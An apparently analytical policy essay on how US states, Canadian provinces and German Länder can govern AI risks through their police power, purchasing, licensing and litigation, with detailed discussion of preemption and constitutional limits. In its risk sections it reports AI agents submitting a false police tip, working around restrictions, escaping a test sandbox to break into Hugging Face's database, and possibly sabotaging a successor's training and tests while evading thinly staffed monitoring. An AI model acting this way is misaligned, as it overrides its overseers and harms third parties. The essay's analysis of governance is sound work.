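# Which AI Risks States and Provinces Can Govern with the Powers They Hold

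## What states and provinces control, and the risks at issue

A subnational government is a government below the national level that makes its own laws or regulations, such as a US state, a Canadian province or a German Land. These governments run much of what people deal with day to day, including driving tests, building permits, schools and most courts, and companies now sell AI systems for use in nearly all of these areas. US states have also written most of the country's AI statutes. State lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler 2025) calls the states "regulators of first resort" on technologies where Congress has been slow to legislate. It is less clear whether state and provincial powers can do much about the gravest risks, because some of those risks arise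 inside a developer's own computers, in activity that licences and permits don't usually cover.

### Powers and roles

A US state's legal authority comes from its police power, a term older than organised police forces. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Police Power* (2006) defines it as a state's inherent and general authority to enact laws that protect the health, safety and welfare of its citizens. Colonial governments used it to act against tanneries that fouled the air and water, to act against sellers of bad food, and to quarantine the sick, according to the LSU Law Center's *The Police Power*. In *Bond v. United States*, the US Supreme Court described it as "broad authority to enact legislation for the public good" (quoted in Federal Bar Association, 2015).

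The federal government has no general power of this kind. It must base each law on a power the Constitution gives it, such as taxing, spending or regulating interstate commerce, though it has interpreted those powers broadly. The Constitution also binds the states and rules out some state AI laws. Canada's constitution, by contrast, lists the provinces' powers, including one over "property and civil rights" that covers most contract, injury and insurance law. It leaves most unlisted powers to the federal Parliament.

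A state can act on AI in seven roles, and in six of them it can often start from existing laws. It is a large buyer. States administer Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, which finances about one dollar in five of national health spending, according to *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* (Sanders 2026). A state also owns land, universities and sometimes computers. It licenses drivers, doctors and buildings, and it regulates insurers. Its courts decide whether a developer pays for an injury, and Kohler notes that this exposure already makes technology companies weigh the cost of foreseeable harm. Its attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, enforces the law and can investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf. It also legislates, lately with statutes aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most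 capable general AI models. A lever is any of these legal or economic powers that can change what a company or user does.

Sanders, who heads a nonprofit that works on AI safety at the state level, argues that states have even more soft power here than formal authority. AI companies want revenue from hospitals, factories and schools, and those customers answer to state regulators, so the regulators' wishes reach the companies through their customers. This is plausible for products, but it is harder to see how that influence would extend to a model the company never sells.

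### Six kinds of risk

The risks in question fall into six kinds.

1. Harm to users of deployed systems: a product in ordinary use hurts the person using it. Plaintiffs in several recent lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides and discouraged users from seeking help from parents or professionals.

2. Physical accidents: a machine under AI control injures or endangers people. In 2026 three driverless cars from the robotaxi company Waymo entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco, according to the state's account in Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

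3. Unauthorised actions by AI agents: a system that carries out tasks by itself does something to the outside world that nobody approved. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the developer Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026).

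4. Misuse for mass harm: someone uses a model to build a weapon or attack critical systems, either through the developer's service or with a stolen copy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

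5. Misalignment and loss of control during training or internal deployment: a model acquires or acts on unintended aims before any customer sees it. An agent that helps to train its successor could poison the training data so that the successor is misaligned too, a route that Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*.

6. Competitive pressure that speeds development past safety work: a company cuts checks because its rivals might. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that sessions of its Claude models spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, which means that a company gains speed each time it removes a person from the process.

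Anyone who steals a trained model's weights, the large file of numbers that makes up the model, can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. A state that regulates only the developer's public service therefore can't control how the stolen copy is used. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it tightened its internal security to make the weights harder to steal and separately limited help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to an announcement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude 4 You*.

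### Which of these are alignment risks

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment and loss of control inside a developer is an alignment risk in this sense, and so are many unauthorised actions by agents. A model that helps a terrorist is not misaligned in this sense, because it is doing what its user asked. Nor is a robotaxi that drives in among traffic cones, which has most likely misread the road. Competitive pressure is not an alignment risk either, but a condition that makes every other risk worse. Chatbots that harm their users are harder to classify. The Institute for Law & AI describes AI companions as engineered to maximise engagement, so one that fosters dependence may be doing roughly what its maker trained it to do.

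Incidents involving AI agents need to be sorted case by case. Careless instructions played a part in the Philadelphia tip, because Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them. The company said that most of the behaviours it disclosed alongside that case were forms of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described its models' actions in another set of incidents, during cybersecurity tests, as misaligned but narrow. The models stuck to the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid evidence. In such cases people assigned the goal, and the model pursued it in ways they had not allowed. Anthropic was judging its own product, though it published a transcript for others to check.

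Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction in ways that people cannot promptly stop or reverse. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research distinguish three degrees: deviations; bounded loss of control, which people can contain, perhaps at great cost; and strict loss of control. They count a series of incidents in 2026 as the first bounded cases in the real world. That label seems too strong for some of them. Their list includes the Anthropic report that disclosed the Philadelphia tip, which the website's records had marked as spam and never reached the police.

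The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, fits the label much better. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) reports that it began as a safety test. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, put two models in a sealed environment, relaxed some of their restrictions and told them to complete a hacking challenge. The models exploited an unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them, reached the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter its production database. Hugging Face took the intruder for an unknown outside adversary. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

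One of the two models was unreleased, which matters for any government that regulates releases. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without a public release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and Pistillo (2025) expected the most advanced systems to be used internally first. By August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) explain that the same underlying model can be riskier when used internally because companies often run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let them write code, start training runs and call on other AI systems.

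Such access makes possible what Pistillo and colleagues call a misalignment cycle. A misaligned agent influences the training of the next model and sabotages the tests that would expose the fault. The developer sees nothing wrong and uses the new model to help develop the one after it. Nobody has shown a full cycle in practice, but human oversight is limited. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them.

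### When a government can act

A government can intervene while a developer trains a model or uses it internally, when the developer releases it, when someone uses it in a regulated activity, or after it has caused harm. The Institute for Law & AI observes that early rules suit irreversible harms, but they require lawmakers to predict those harms and they are imprecise. For example, a model's virology capabilities may help someone develop a vaccine or a bioweapon, and nobody can tell which during training. Rules on use can be far more precise, provided that someone can monitor how the model is used. Rules that respond to harm let lawmakers learn from events, but only after people have been hurt.

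States' older powers mostly take effect late, since a licence attaches to an activity and a lawsuit to an injury. Kwon and Casper find some of the same delay in the newer AI laws, which borrow from product regulation the idea that duties begin when something reaches the market. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing. An AI developer can also retrain an internal system continuously while staff rely on it, so no particular day marks the end of training and the start of use.

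### Five questions for every lever

Whether a state can govern a risk depends partly on whether it has legal power over the actor or the activity. Ordinary enforcement needs a defendant whom a court can identify and compel. The Institute for Law & AI lists cases where this requirement isn't met: foreign adversaries, anonymous criminals, autonomous systems, and diffuse harms for which no single defendant is responsible. A state can enforce its laws much more easily against a developer with offices and customers there than against the person who stole the developer's model weights.

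Even a government with a hold has to be able to see the risk. Released products leave traces in user complaints, press coverage and outside research. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment leaves none, so regulators know only what the company tells them. Even though Claude submitted the false tip on a public website, the Philadelphia police first heard of it when Anthropic notified them more than eleven weeks later.

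Someone must also be able to define safe conduct and check for it. This requirement is where alignment differs most from the subjects states are used to. No developer has a reliable method for training models to pursue only the intended goals. Tests for misalignment are also weak, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish production models from "Hacker-Opus", a model deliberately trained to be misaligned. A state can still check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but passing them may be only weak evidence that a model is aligned.

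Whether a state can govern a risk depends partly on whether its sanction is large enough and arrives before the harm is irreversible. A company may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business, but the Institute for Law & AI stresses that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, which is a reason to spend on detection before raising penalties. Timing is the harder problem. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, yet the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A state agency with no access to the company's machines would take even longer to intervene.

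Finally, a state or province has less control over an actor that can avoid its rules by leaving. A developer can train in one state and sell in another, so a rule tied to the place of training is easier to escape than one tied to sales in a market as large as California's. A rule that binds only established companies may also shift the activity to less scrupulous ones where entering the market is cheap, the Institute for Law & AI warns.

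### An easy case: a robotaxi on a city street

For a robotaxi carrying passengers through San Francisco, a state has good answers to all five questions. California tested most of them in November 2026, although its action concerned freeways. The state has a clear hold because the car uses public roads and the company needs the state's permission to run it there. On 11 November, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction covered the company's permits for both driverless testing and deployment, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

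People can see the risk from self-driving cars without special access. Highway workers and other motorists share the road with the cars, and city streets have even more witnesses. One driver filmed a Waymo as it tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

Safe conduct is also easy to define in a case like this. A car should stay out of closed work zones and not overtake the police, and anyone can check whether it did. Getting the software to comply was harder. The DMV acted because Waymo's cars kept entering work zones after earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to the company's freeway rides in the state that year.

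The sanction immediately took away part of the company's business, which hurts more than most fines. By Waymo's account, it also came before any collisions or injuries, at least at the Highway 101 site. A fatal crash cannot be undone, but road accidents happen one car at a time and near misses usually come first, so a regulator can learn from small failures before it faces large ones.

A company cannot provide taxi rides in San Francisco from Nevada. Waymo could stop serving the city, but that would also remove the risk its cars pose there. Waymo instead went further than the order required. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway rides in five areas, and that it also suspended them in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority, to "evaluate our performance".

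## Constitutional and federal limits on state action

California could order Waymo off its freeways because the freeways are in California, and the order applied only there. A rule for model developers is harder to confine to one state. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a California or New York law can change what people in Ohio can buy. Technology investors and the Trump administration have cited this effect to argue that states should not regulate how companies build AI. Their legal arguments draw on the Constitution's Commerce Clause, the First Amendment's protection of speech, and federal legislation, most of which Congress hasn't passed yet.

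### When federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, and when federal law displaces state law, this is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, with a clause that lists what states may not do. Courts then decide whether a given state law falls within the clause's wording. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) shows that a clause's reach depends heavily on its verb. A clause about state laws "relating to" a subject covers any law with a connection to it. The federal spam statute displaces only laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so a judge can usually decide whether a state law is preempted by reading its text.

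Courts can also infer preemption without a preemption clause. They do so if federal rules cover a field so completely that they leave no room for state rules, if nobody could obey both the federal and state laws, or if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. In areas that states have long regulated, such as health and safety, judges presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it made that purpose clear. Congress can also protect state power, as the McCarran-Ferguson Act does by leaving most insurance regulation to the states. Authority over driving is divided, with the federal government setting vehicle design standards and states licensing drivers.

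Federal preemption currently places few limits on state AI laws because Congress has passed no general statute on AI development that they could conflict with. The president can direct federal agencies by executive order but can't repeal a state statute that way, and an agency can preempt state law only under a power that Congress gave it.

### The Commerce Clause after the pork case

Courts interpret Congress's power over interstate commerce as implicitly limiting state laws, even where Congress has not acted. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts almost always strike down laws that favour in-state businesses over outsiders. Under the more lenient *Pike* test, from a 1970 case, they strike down a law that treats both alike only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits. Some courts also strike down laws that control transactions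 taking place wholly in other states. The doctrine largely exempts states when they are buying for themselves rather than regulating.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court applied these ideas to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement. Most of the farms affected were in other states. All nine justices declined to treat a law as unconstitutional merely because it has effects outside the state, but they split over *Pike*. Four of the five who upheld the ban thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. Justice Barrett, the fifth, thought they had, but that judges cannot weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections. The other four justices, led by Chief Justice Roberts, would have sent the case back for a lower court to consider the balance.

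In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), who write for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, argue that the decision leaves plenty of room to challenge state AI laws. They point out that six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test and that the Court relied on pork producers having choices. A producer could raise every pig to the Californian standard, keep a separate herd for California, or stop selling there, and could pass at least some of the cost to consumers.

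A small AI company, they argue, has few such choices. It can't easily keep its model out of one state, especially if anyone can download it. New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, applied in the version they examined to models deployed even partly in New York. A developer in Seattle could therefore face liability because a stranger built a New York service on its model. They add that a company that must assess rare catastrophes may have fewer engineers to fix everyday safety faults. They think the objection to out-of-state control is still viable, because in 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota drug-pricing law for regulating sales between manufacturers and wholesalers elsewhere. They conclude that Congress should govern the national market in AI models and that states should police harmful uses, such as fraud, within their borders.

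Other legal scholars expect most state AI laws to survive. Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argued in a 2023 law review article about internet regulation that online companies can often tell where their users are, so they can apply one state's rules only to that state's users. This makes a digital firm more like the farmer who keeps a separate herd. The Institute for Law & AI reviewed a draft of the president's order on state AI laws in November 2025 and thought the order's Commerce Clause theory was weak after *Ross*, where compliance costs alone were not enough to strike down the pork law. The state safety laws for frontier developers also put their main duties on companies with large revenues, so they would mostly not apply to the kind of start-up Perault and Ramaswamy worry about.

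The separate herd is a poor analogy for training, though, because a company can block users in New York but can't afford to train a New York edition of a frontier model. If a state dictates how the model is built, it sets a national standard, and Perault and Ramaswamy have a serious argument against that. Their argument is much weaker against a duty to publish a safety plan, which doesn't change the model. California could also defend a rule on development more easily than a state like Illinois could. Bullock notes that most of the relevant employees of frontier companies live in California, so its rule would largely govern conduct inside the state. Under the *Pike* balancing test, nobody can reliably quantify the benefit of a slightly lower chance of catastrophe, and on Barrett's reasoning that difficulty helps the state.

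### Disclosure, outputs and the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits laws that make a company speak as well as laws that silence it. Courts are lenient when a state makes a seller disclose information about its product, provided the disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably serves a legitimate aim such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. Other compelled statements can face strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass, which requires the state to prove that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

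Perault and Ramaswamy point to recent cases in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that disclosure mandates for social media companies burdened free speech. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required platforms to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court saw this as forcing companies to give opinions on contested subjects. An AI safety law could run into the same problem. Training datasets and test results are matters of fact, but a developer's view of how likely its model is to escape human control is closer to an opinion. A state's law would be more likely to survive a challenge if it required developers to disclose test results rather than their own judgment of the risk.

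The Supreme Court has not decided whether the text or images that a model generates are anyone's speech. If they are, a state law that bans a particular kind of output will usually face strict scrutiny, unless the content belongs to a category that the First Amendment leaves unprotected, such as obscenity or fraud. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election material on free speech grounds. This limit matters mainly for laws on chatbots and synthetic images. OpenAI's models were not expressing anything when they broke into Hugging Face's database, so the First Amendment would be unlikely to prevent a state from punishing a developer for such a break-in.

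### What Washington has tried without a statute

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop most state AI regulation. The House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of a large budget bill, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed it in the Senate. The moratorium was unpopular in both parties. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

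President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 then told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. Section 8 asked officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress, but told them to leave certain subjects to the states: child safety, state governments' own procurement and use of AI, and computing infrastructure such as data centres. Those exclusions apply only to the proposed bill, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law. Even so, they are a fair guide to the state powers that the administration is least inclined to contest.

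The White House followed in March 2026 with a legislative framework that describes AI development as inherently interstate, and therefore a matter for Congress. That is a weak legal argument, since pork production is interstate too and California may still regulate the pork sold in its shops, but it had more force as a message to Congress. In the same month Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had criticised earlier proposals to limit state regulation without a federal law, released a draft bill of nearly 300 pages that supported the December order, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the draft would have overridden at least some state laws, with exceptions for some consumer protection powers.

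### What the courts have decided

xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded, has brought several of the main challenges to state AI laws. Its cases have produced few answers to the constitutional questions.

xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and compelled it to speak. In March 2026, a federal district judge refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. This is the closest xAI's cases have come to a ruling on the merits, but the judge was predicting the outcome from an early record. The decision does not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional, and it does not bind other courts.

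Minnesota has so far kept its ban on "nudification" technology in force on procedural grounds alone. The technology alters a picture of a person to add realistic intimate parts that the original did not show, and the penalty is $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI asked for emergency relief on 29 July 2026, nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect. The judge refused on 31 July because the delay suggested that the harm was not immediate. On 4 September the judge also denied a longer injunction, mainly over the same lack of diligence, and found no irreparable harm. The opinion did not discuss whether xAI was likely to succeed on its First Amendment claim. xAI appealed the same day. Minnesota can enforce the ban in the meantime, but another state that copies it can't yet cite a decision that such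 bans are constitutional.

Colorado's dispute ended before any court ruled on the law at issue. The state had enacted it in 2024 to prohibit algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI challenged the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on the company's side, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The legislature then repealed the law and replaced it with SB 189, which Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business. The lawsuit may have added pressure, but Colorado was already reconsidering the law. Perault and Ramaswamy had reported in 2025 that the governor was campaigning to amend it, despite having signed it, and that legislators had postponed its start.

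### How the federal clause has narrowed

Congress could settle many of these arguments by statute. On 4 June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Section 121 would bar states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States would keep laws of general application, common law remedies, and laws about what happens once a model is deployed. The ban would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it.

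"Development" in the draft means what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing the training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. Misalignment arises during exactly these activities. States would have kept their authority over products, where they already have many powers, but lost most of their ability to write special rules for what happens inside the developer. The federal government would have regulated development instead, through its own disclosure and audit rules. State attorneys general could have requested the reports and sued over violations, but their suits would have had to wait if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations.

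State politicians quickly objected. More than 200 state legislators, 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, wrote to Congress on 16 June to demand that it remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Bullock's criticism was less predictable, because he considered the draft's safety provisions the best yet proposed at federal level. He argues that no state agency can match the Commerce Department at writing detailed technical rules. But he judged the draft, as written, worse than nothing. States pass AI laws far more readily than Congress does, so broad preemption might lock in the rules of 2026 while the models and their risks kept growing.

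On 23 July the sponsors presented a narrower bill. Section 9 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, third-party audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, set terms for their own purchases, and regulate the businesses and people who use AI. Unlike the June clause, section 9 has no expiry date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. According to Trahan's office, the narrower scope won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge. Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, considered the bill an improvement on the June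 draft but still wanted critical changes, and objected that it gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

The July clause would take away from states disclosure, audits and incident reports, which are how a state would find out about a misaligned model inside a developer. A state law that ordered developers to guard their model weights, or to keep a person in charge of agents that train other models, might survive because it is not obviously a rule about any of those three subjects. A court could still find that it conflicts with the federal scheme. If it did survive, the state would have little means of checking whether developers complied. The word "new" in the clause is also unclear. The sponsors plainly intend to displace SB 53, but a lawyer for California could argue that duties already in force are not new.

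On 19 November Trahan announced revisions that would keep stronger state standards, a bigger change than the one in July. The July bill made the federal rules both a floor and a ceiling within its three subjects. If the rules are only a floor, California can set stricter standards than the federal government, and developers lose the "single, clear national standard" that Trahan offered them in July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026).

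### Bullock's test, applied to AB 2013

The June draft may never pass, but later bills may borrow its central phrase, "specifically regulating." Bullock could not find the phrase in any existing preemption law, so no precedent fixes its meaning. Some commentators read it narrowly and thought the draft would displace only the three frontier safety laws. Bullock expects courts to consider what a state law does in practice, regardless of its stated subject.

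His main precedent also concerns a Californian restriction on pork. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the state had banned the sale of meat from animals that could no longer walk. A federal statute barred states from adding their own requirements for the operation of slaughterhouses, but California argued that it was regulating sales. The Supreme Court disagreed because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, a state could impose any rule it liked on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in some other way. California lost in *Harris* but won in *Ross* with a law of similar design. The main difference was that Congress had written a preemption clause into the federal statute in *Harris*.

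Bullock infers that the draft would preempt any law that functions primarily to regulate development, or that a company can realistically obey only by changing how it develops models. AB 2013 requires a developer to publish a summary of its training data when it makes a system available to Californians. The law therefore appears to regulate release, which the draft leaves to the states, but in substance it concerns training. Bullock puts it among the laws that the draft would "almost certainly" preempt, and the sponsors agreed with him about this law. The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan list AB 2013 as preempted and criticize it for applying to start-ups and open-source developers as well as to the largest companies.

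The outcome under the second half of Bullock's test is less certain. A developer can obey AB 2013 by writing a summary, without changing how it trains its model. California could also point out that the draft expressly protects state laws on "offering" a model, a protection for sales that the state did not have in *Harris*. A court might well side with Bullock anyway, since AB 2013 is entirely about training data, but "almost certainly" is too strong.

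His method is more worrying for laws that look safe. His example is state child safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's, which apply to the companies that operate them. If an operator can comply with filters and age checks, the law governs a product already in use. If the only realistic way to comply is to fine-tune the model before release, the law regulates development and might not survive. The answer could change as the technology does, and legislators would not know in advance how a law would be classified. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this trouble by listing subjects instead. AB 2013 would probably survive the act, because a general summary of training data isn't a disclosure about catastrophic risk.

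### Congress after the midterms

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

They will face different majorities, because Democrats won the midterm elections in November and are set to hold both chambers from January (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Axios had predicted in June that if Democrats retook the House, the party's own AI framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal as the main bill. That prospect may help explain why her November revisions moved towards the states' position, though Massachusetts legislators had been asking her for this since the summer. Trump keeps his veto and most bills need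 60 votes in the Senate, so a Democratic bill without preemption would have trouble becoming law, as would a Republican bill that overrides the states. Klaassen and colleagues expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections, but say a federal standard could follow. For now, the states' authority over AI development remains largely intact, but a company or legislature planning several years ahead can't rely on that lasting.

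### Canada and Germany

Canada's constitution assigns some subjects to the federal Parliament and others to the provinces. To decide which government may pass a law, courts identify the law's dominant purpose and determine whose list of subjects it falls under. The provinces' power over property and civil rights covers most business regulation, which puts them in a stronger starting position than any US state if the federal government tries to take over regulation. Parliament has powers over criminal law and over trade and commerce, but Canadian courts have read the trade power much more narrowly than American courts read the Commerce Clause.

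Securities regulation shows how Canada might divide authority over AI. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a federal plan to regulate the whole securities industry, because the day-to-day regulation of that business belongs to the provinces. In 2018 it accepted a narrower federal scheme aimed at systemic risk, the danger that one failure spreads through the national economy. By analogy, a province could set the ordinary rules for AI products while Ottawa dealt with catastrophic risks that no province can contain. No court has ruled on that division for AI. The main federal AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. Where valid federal and provincial laws conflict, the federal one prevails, but Canadian courts do not infer from a thorough federal law that the provinces cannot legislate on the same subject.

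Germany's Länder have less room. In many economic subjects they may legislate only as long as, and to the extent that, the federal parliament has not. European Union law takes precedence over both federal and Land law, and the EU's AI Act, which applies directly, already has rules for developers of general-purpose models. A Land that wanted its own version of SB 53 would find the subject already regulated. The Länder do control schools and most policing, and can decide whether to use AI there, within limits set by individual rights. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court held that Hesse and Hamburg had given their police too much freedom to run automated analysis on personal data.

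## Government purchasing

A state that pays for an AI system can set conditions on it without passing a law, and even the preemption bill that the president called for in December 2025 was meant to preserve that power. Kim and Kesari's *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, identified 621 AI contracts across all 50 states, with a modest median value of about $1 million. Dedyaev's *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) compared thirty government uses of AI and found that state systems often combine help for the public with gatekeeping, particularly in welfare and public health.

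### From need to termination

A state labour department that wants an AI agent to handle unemployment claims can hold a competition, use an exemption for emergencies or sole suppliers, or join a cooperative contract that another state has negotiated. The department works through every step of the purchase itself only if it holds a competition.

When the department defines its need, it also decides how much power to give the agent. An agent that drafts letters can do less damage than one that can stop payments. San José, California, screens purchases at this point. The city's Digital Privacy Office approves low-risk requests quickly and carries out impact assessments of high-risk ones. Screening fails if nobody submits the software for review, which can happen with purchases priced below the review threshold, subscriptions, and donated software (*Fairness Theatre*, 2026).

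The department then writes a specification that every bidder must meet. It could require that a person approve each fraud finding and that the agent have no access to the payment system. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which is about AI in public spaces, recommends that contracts list forbidden uses as well as intended ones. Officials can check a bid against such a list, but whoever writes it has to know which uses to forbid. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the reports of 18 state AI committees and found their discussion of risks cursory and unspecific, so the reports would give a purchasing officer little to copy.

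Vendors next attest to their own safeguards. An attestation is easy to collect but is weak evidence unless the state makes it a term of the contract and can test whether it is true. Useful terms include a right to audit, access to the system's logs, and a requirement for new approval when the vendor changes the underlying model. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida, and found that 77% were standard boilerplate, 5.3% concerned transparency (including audit rights), and 2.4% concerned fairness and accountability. A contract may need only one good audit clause, but these contracts averaged slightly less than one transparency provision each, and some of those provisions only require reports.

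The department can test the system before accepting it. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), which advises governments on purchasing, tells state buyers to require a paid pilot and to ask for real-world data instead of controlled benchmark results. For the claims agent, a good pilot would include files that it cannot finish within its permissions, because Anthropic's agents misbehaved mostly when they met such obstacles. This is much easier than testing whether a model is aligned in general, because the department knows the right answers to old claims and can see whether the agent touched anything it shouldn't have. A model that recognises the test may still behave differently afterwards, so someone has to keep reading the logs.

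States have been careless about monitoring. California's agencies must report their high-risk automated systems every year. According to *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026), they reported none in 2025, but in 2026 officials found six in use, including some that agencies should have reported the year before.

If the agent fails, the state can cut off its access at once, then withhold payment, cancel the contract or decline to renew it. The state can also ban the vendor from future contracts (debarment). But agencies find it hard to leave a vendor. The average contract in EPIC's data ran for seven years, and by the end of that time the staff may know the vendor's software better than the process it replaced.

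Michigan bought its unemployment fraud detection system, MiDAS, without most of these checks. The state hired a company to build it in 2013, and over two years the system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. Kim and Kesari put its false-positive rate at 93% and say that the contract had no meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent audits. They think such provisions could have exposed the fault in time. That seems right, though with an error rate that high, a trial on a few hundred old claims would also have exposed it. Michigan's contract for the replacement, worth about $78 million over ten years, lacked the same provisions.

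### Buyer or regulator

Under the market participant doctrine, the dormant Commerce Clause does not apply to a state when it buys or sells as a private business would. Two Supreme Court cases about federal labour law show where the Court draws a similar line between buying and regulating.

Wisconsin refused to buy from any company that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. It barred Gould Inc. for violations by divisions outside Wisconsin that Gould no longer owned. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc.* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law preempted the ban. Wisconsin admitted that it wanted to deter labour violations, which Congress had made the job of a federal board. The Court therefore found the ban "tantamount to regulation", even though the state was only deciding how to spend its money.

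In the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), by contrast, the state agency won. The Massachusetts agency was under a court order to clean up the harbour, at an expected cost of $6.1 billion, and the order made no allowance for delays from labour disputes. The agency required every contractor to accept a union agreement that included a ten-year promise not to strike. Non-union builders sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them because a private owner in a hurry might have insisted on the same condition, and because it was "specifically tailored to one particular job". The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, later upheld similar agreements on several New York City projects, so a state can probably reuse a clause without turning it into regulation.

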